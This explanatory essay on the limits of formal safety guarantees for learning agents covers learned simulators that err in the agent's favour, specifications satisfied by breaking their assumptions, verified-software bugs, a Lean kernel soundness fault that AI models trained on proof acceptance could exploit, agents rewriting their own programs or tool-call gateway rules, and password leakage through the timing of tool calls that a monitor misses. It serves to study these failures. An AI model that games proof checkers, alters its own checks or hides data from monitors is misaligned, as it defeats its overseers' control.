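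Experiments fit the idea that short horizons help. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards for a simulated robot that swings itself upright, and found little sign of exploitation. It attributed this to the short horizon and to the agent replanning at every step. Training inside a flawed model can also improve a policy. In *HaWMPO* (2026), robot policies started with an average success rate of 48.7 percent on simulated tasks. Training them in a learned simulator with an existing method brought the rate to 56.8 percent, compared with 63.7 percent for a new method that gives less weight to unreliable predictions.

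But learned simulators can err in the agent's favour even when nobody is optimising against them. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested robot simulators that tended to show failed grasps as successes. The trend in its results implies that the older simulators would show a policy that always fails succeeding about 9 percent of the time. An agent trained in one of them could earn reward for grasps that don't work.

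Another approach is to repair the model. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people two predicted runs and asking which is more physically realistic. The wording matters because someone asked which run is better at the task might choose one that reaches the goal quickly by going through a wall. In the experiments, a program that knew the true rules made the comparisons instead of people. With 1,600 comparisons, concentrated where the model was least certain, the model's accuracy in small mazes rose from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. However, an agent needs only one remaining gap in a wall, and the experiments did not test whether it could still find one.

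### Satisfying a specification by breaking its assumptions

An agent can exploit a specification even when the model contains no errors. Most specifications have the form *A* ⇒ *G*: if the environment satisfies the assumptions *A*, the agent guarantees *G*. This implication is also true whenever *A* is false, so an agent can satisfy it by making *A* false. For example, the water tank's specification assumes an inflow of at most 2 litres per second. An agent that could damage the inlet and so exceed this limit would satisfy the specification even if the tank overflowed.

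Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show that software for computing strategies regularly produces solutions of this kind. Their example is a maze with two rows of three cells, where walls allow movement between the rows only in the middle column. A robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. A second robot gets in its way, and the specification assumes that this second robot will keep visiting the other two corners. If GF means "again and again, forever", the specification is

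(GF other at lower left ∧ GF other at upper right)
→ (GF robot at upper left ∧ GF robot at lower right)

Without this assumption, the second robot could stop in the middle column and block the way for good. The intended solution is for the robot to wait until the other has passed and then cross.

The synthesis tool slugs found an easier solution. Once the second robot has moved to the upper row, the first robot drives to the lower left corner and stays there. The second robot can then never return to that corner, so the assumption is false. This satisfies the specification, even though the first robot never reaches the upper left. Slugs is a conventional solver, so this kind of exploitation can happen without machine learning or any intention to deceive.

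Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement that the robot must always leave the environment a way to satisfy its assumptions. Let *L* be the set of runs that can occur under the robot's strategy, and let *L*ₐ be the runs in *L* that satisfy the assumptions. The requirement is

beginnings(*L*) = beginnings(*L*ₐ)

where "beginnings" means all the finite first parts of those runs. In other words, however a run has gone so far, it must be possible to continue it so that the assumptions hold. When the robot parks in the corner, no such continuation exists, so the new algorithm rejects that strategy and finds the intended one. The algorithm has four nested loops instead of the usual three, but the work still grows only with the square of the number of states.

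This is a good repair with modest drawbacks, but it protects only the assumptions someone wrote down. If both robots relied on a charger missing from the maze model, the first robot could block the charger and still meet the new requirement.

### The oscillator that became a radio

Physical devices have many such unlisted dependencies. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. A program repeatedly changed the connections between transistors on a real circuit board and kept the versions whose output came closest to the target. One successful circuit used the board's wiring as an aerial to pick up radio waves from nearby computers, and amplified them instead of generating its own signal.

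Nobody had listed radio waves from the room as an input, but the evolving circuits could still use them because selection depended on each circuit's measured output, which the radio waves affected.

In a model that contained only the transistors and their connections, this circuit's output would have been flat, so a verifier would have shown that it doesn't oscillate. But if the engineers had wanted to prove only that the circuit never draws more than one watt, it could have passed, and they might not have learned that it depended on the computer next to it. The evolved radio is therefore a warning mainly about agents that improve by trial and error in the real world while a proof covers some narrower property.

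### Bugs in verified software

Verified software has gaps in similar places. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several computers cooperate. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system and network. They violated assumptions the proofs relied on. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves in more than eight months of work, which included a deliberate search for errors there.

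*Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the example of a specification that leaves open whether a system carries out each request at most once. If a reply gets lost and the client sends its request again, a server without this guarantee might make the same payment twice.

A similar case from April 2026 involves lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in the proof language Lean. The main theorem states that for any data under one gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent attacked the program with about 106 million automatically generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find two faults outside the proofs:

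- The part that reads the headers of ZIP files, which nobody had verified, believed whatever file size a header gave. A file of 156 bytes could claim to contain several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve the memory.
- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on, added 24 bytes to each requested size. For the largest size a 64-bit number can express, the total wrapped around to 23 bytes. The program could then write far more data than the reserved memory could hold.

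This is strong evidence that verification works where people apply it, and that an attacker should look for faults in unverified code instead. The second fault is more troubling because everything proved about a running Lean program depends on the runtime being correct, just as seL4's original proof depended on a correct compiler.

The boundary between verified and unverified code is sometimes disputed. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries whose makers advertise formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. According to Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, the makers replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code (*We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, 2026). The company disputes this. The distinction hardly matters to users,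 since they run both kinds of code.

Programs can also pass verification without doing what people wanted. In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), language models wrote programs together with proofs, and 11 to 15 percent of the programs that passed a strict form of verification still failed hidden tests. According to the paper, a wrong specification is only one possible explanation for these failures.

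### Faults in the proof checker

Everything so far assumes that the checker accepts only valid proofs. Until a fix in July 2026, the Lean kernel, the small central program that checks every Lean proof, had a fault that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one (Lean, 2026). A separate checker didn't have this fault but had another, and a researcher showed that one false proof could exploit both. Using two checkers is still safer than using one, but it protects less against an adversary who can study both.

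AI companies are likely to train models by rewarding them whenever Lean accepts their proofs, which would also reward a model for exploiting a fault in Lean. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two formal-methods specialists, who both expect AI systems to cheat in this way, bet on whether a false proof will soon survive expert scrutiny for days. One thinks it will, because training often produces models that cheat and their abilities are improving fast. The other thinks experts will notice sooner, because they can inspect a proof in many ways and an exploit that gets past Lean's kernel usually looks odd in at least one of them.

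The second argument is persuasive for short proofs of famous theorems, which many people will examine. It is much weaker for the 5.3 million lines of proof about Signal's code, or for an agent that submits a new safety proof every minute.

### Agents inside their environment

A false proof harms people only if someone acts on it, but an agent can also affect the machinery meant to control it. An MDP separates the agent from its environment, and only actions and observations pass between them. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare such an agent to someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game, can think about it as a whole, and can't be harmed by it. Real agents are made of the same material as their surroundings and can damage or change themselves.

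The corridor robot's policy, for example, runs on a chip inside the robot, but the eight-state model has no state in which the chip overheats or a fall damages its memory. The proof that the robot always moves slowly therefore assumes that the chip keeps running the same policy. A software agent that can write files might be able to change its own program, or the rules of the gateway that checks its tool calls. Even an agent that could only read memory might be able to make these changes with a Rowhammer attack.

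Demski and Garrabrant also argue that an embedded agent can't hold an exact model of its world. A complete model of the building would have to cover everything in it, including the robot's computer and therefore the model itself, so it couldn't fit inside the robot.

This is a serious objection to any guarantee that needs an exact model, but many proofs don't need one. The statement that a person may walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second takes very little memory, yet it covers an enormous number of possible people. Engineers can treat the agent's hardware in the same way. They could let the controller in the model output anything once the chip exceeds a certain temperature, and then prove that a separate circuit cuts the motor's power before then. The hard part is knowing every way the agent can affect its own hardware.

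### Guarantees without an exact model

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is an attempt to build a theory of learning for agents in this position. An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its belief over complete theories of the world, and the usual guarantees require one of them to be true. Bengio and colleagues' bound on harm has this requirement. An infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses can be incomplete. Each one is a set *K* of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by the worst of them:

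choose *π* to maximise the minimum of E[reward], over all distributions in *K*

One hypothesis might be that the risk per slow step is at most 0.003 in every cell of the corridor, without specifying how the risk varies between cells. The real corridor can fit this hypothesis even if none of the agent's detailed theories includes its pattern of worn patches and puddles.

An interval MDP is a simple example of such a set. Infra-Bayesianism adds rules for holding many sets at once and updating them consistently as evidence arrives. Under suitable conditions, an agent whose hypotheses include a correct one will eventually do about as well as the best policy for that hypothesis's worst case. These conditions generally require that the agent can recover from any mistake it makes while learning, which is a severe limitation for safety. The theory also gives no guarantee if every hypothesis is wrong,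 though an incomplete hypothesis is much easier to get right than a complete one. It is still mostly mathematics, and nobody has used it to certify a robot or a software agent.

### Proofs that cover every policy

The best reply to the problem of exploitation is that a proof can cover every policy the agent might adopt. The water tank's shield keeps the tank from overflowing in the model whatever the agent behind it has learned:

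for every policy *π* that the shield allows, *M*, *π* ⊨ *P*

where *M* is the environment model and *P* is the safety property. A search for a policy that violates *P* in *M* will fail because no such policy exists, and a more capable agent will search no more successfully than a weak one. Krasowski and colleagues' results with five learning algorithms fit this.

A limit on the model's error can be equally strong. If the model is wrong by at most *e* for every state and action, the earlier bound of *H* × *e* on the extra risk over *H* steps holds for every policy, so even an agent that looked for the model's weakest points couldn't exceed it. But if *e* is only an average over states that an earlier policy visited, an agent can go where the error is larger. In a model with 1,000 combinations of state and action, the average error could be 0.001 because the model is completely wrong about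 one combination and right about the rest.

This reply is correct for everything the model contains, but it fails for channels the model omits, where optimisation can make matters worse. Suppose 10,000 plans for a delivery all pass the proof, and ten of them save time by pushing through a fire door that isn't in the model and might hit someone on the other side. A robot that picked a plan at random would use the door once in a thousand deliveries, while one that had learned which plans are fastest would use it every time.

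If the second robot plans only with the verified model, it can't know that the door saves time and would use it only by chance. It can find out by learning from real deliveries, as the evolved circuit did, or it may already know about doors from earlier training, as a large language model would. Engineers can reduce the risk from learning on the job by fixing the policy before deployment, but then the agent can't adapt. They can't easily remove a language model's existing knowledge of doors.

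A model monitor would help in some of these cases. If the robot can't leave the corridor in the model, the monitor will report a mismatch as soon as the real robot appears on the other side of the fire door. It would also have detected an oscillating signal from a circuit whose predicted output was flat. But it can't detect effects on things nobody measures. A software agent could reveal a customer's password through the timing of permitted tool calls, even if every call matched its contract.
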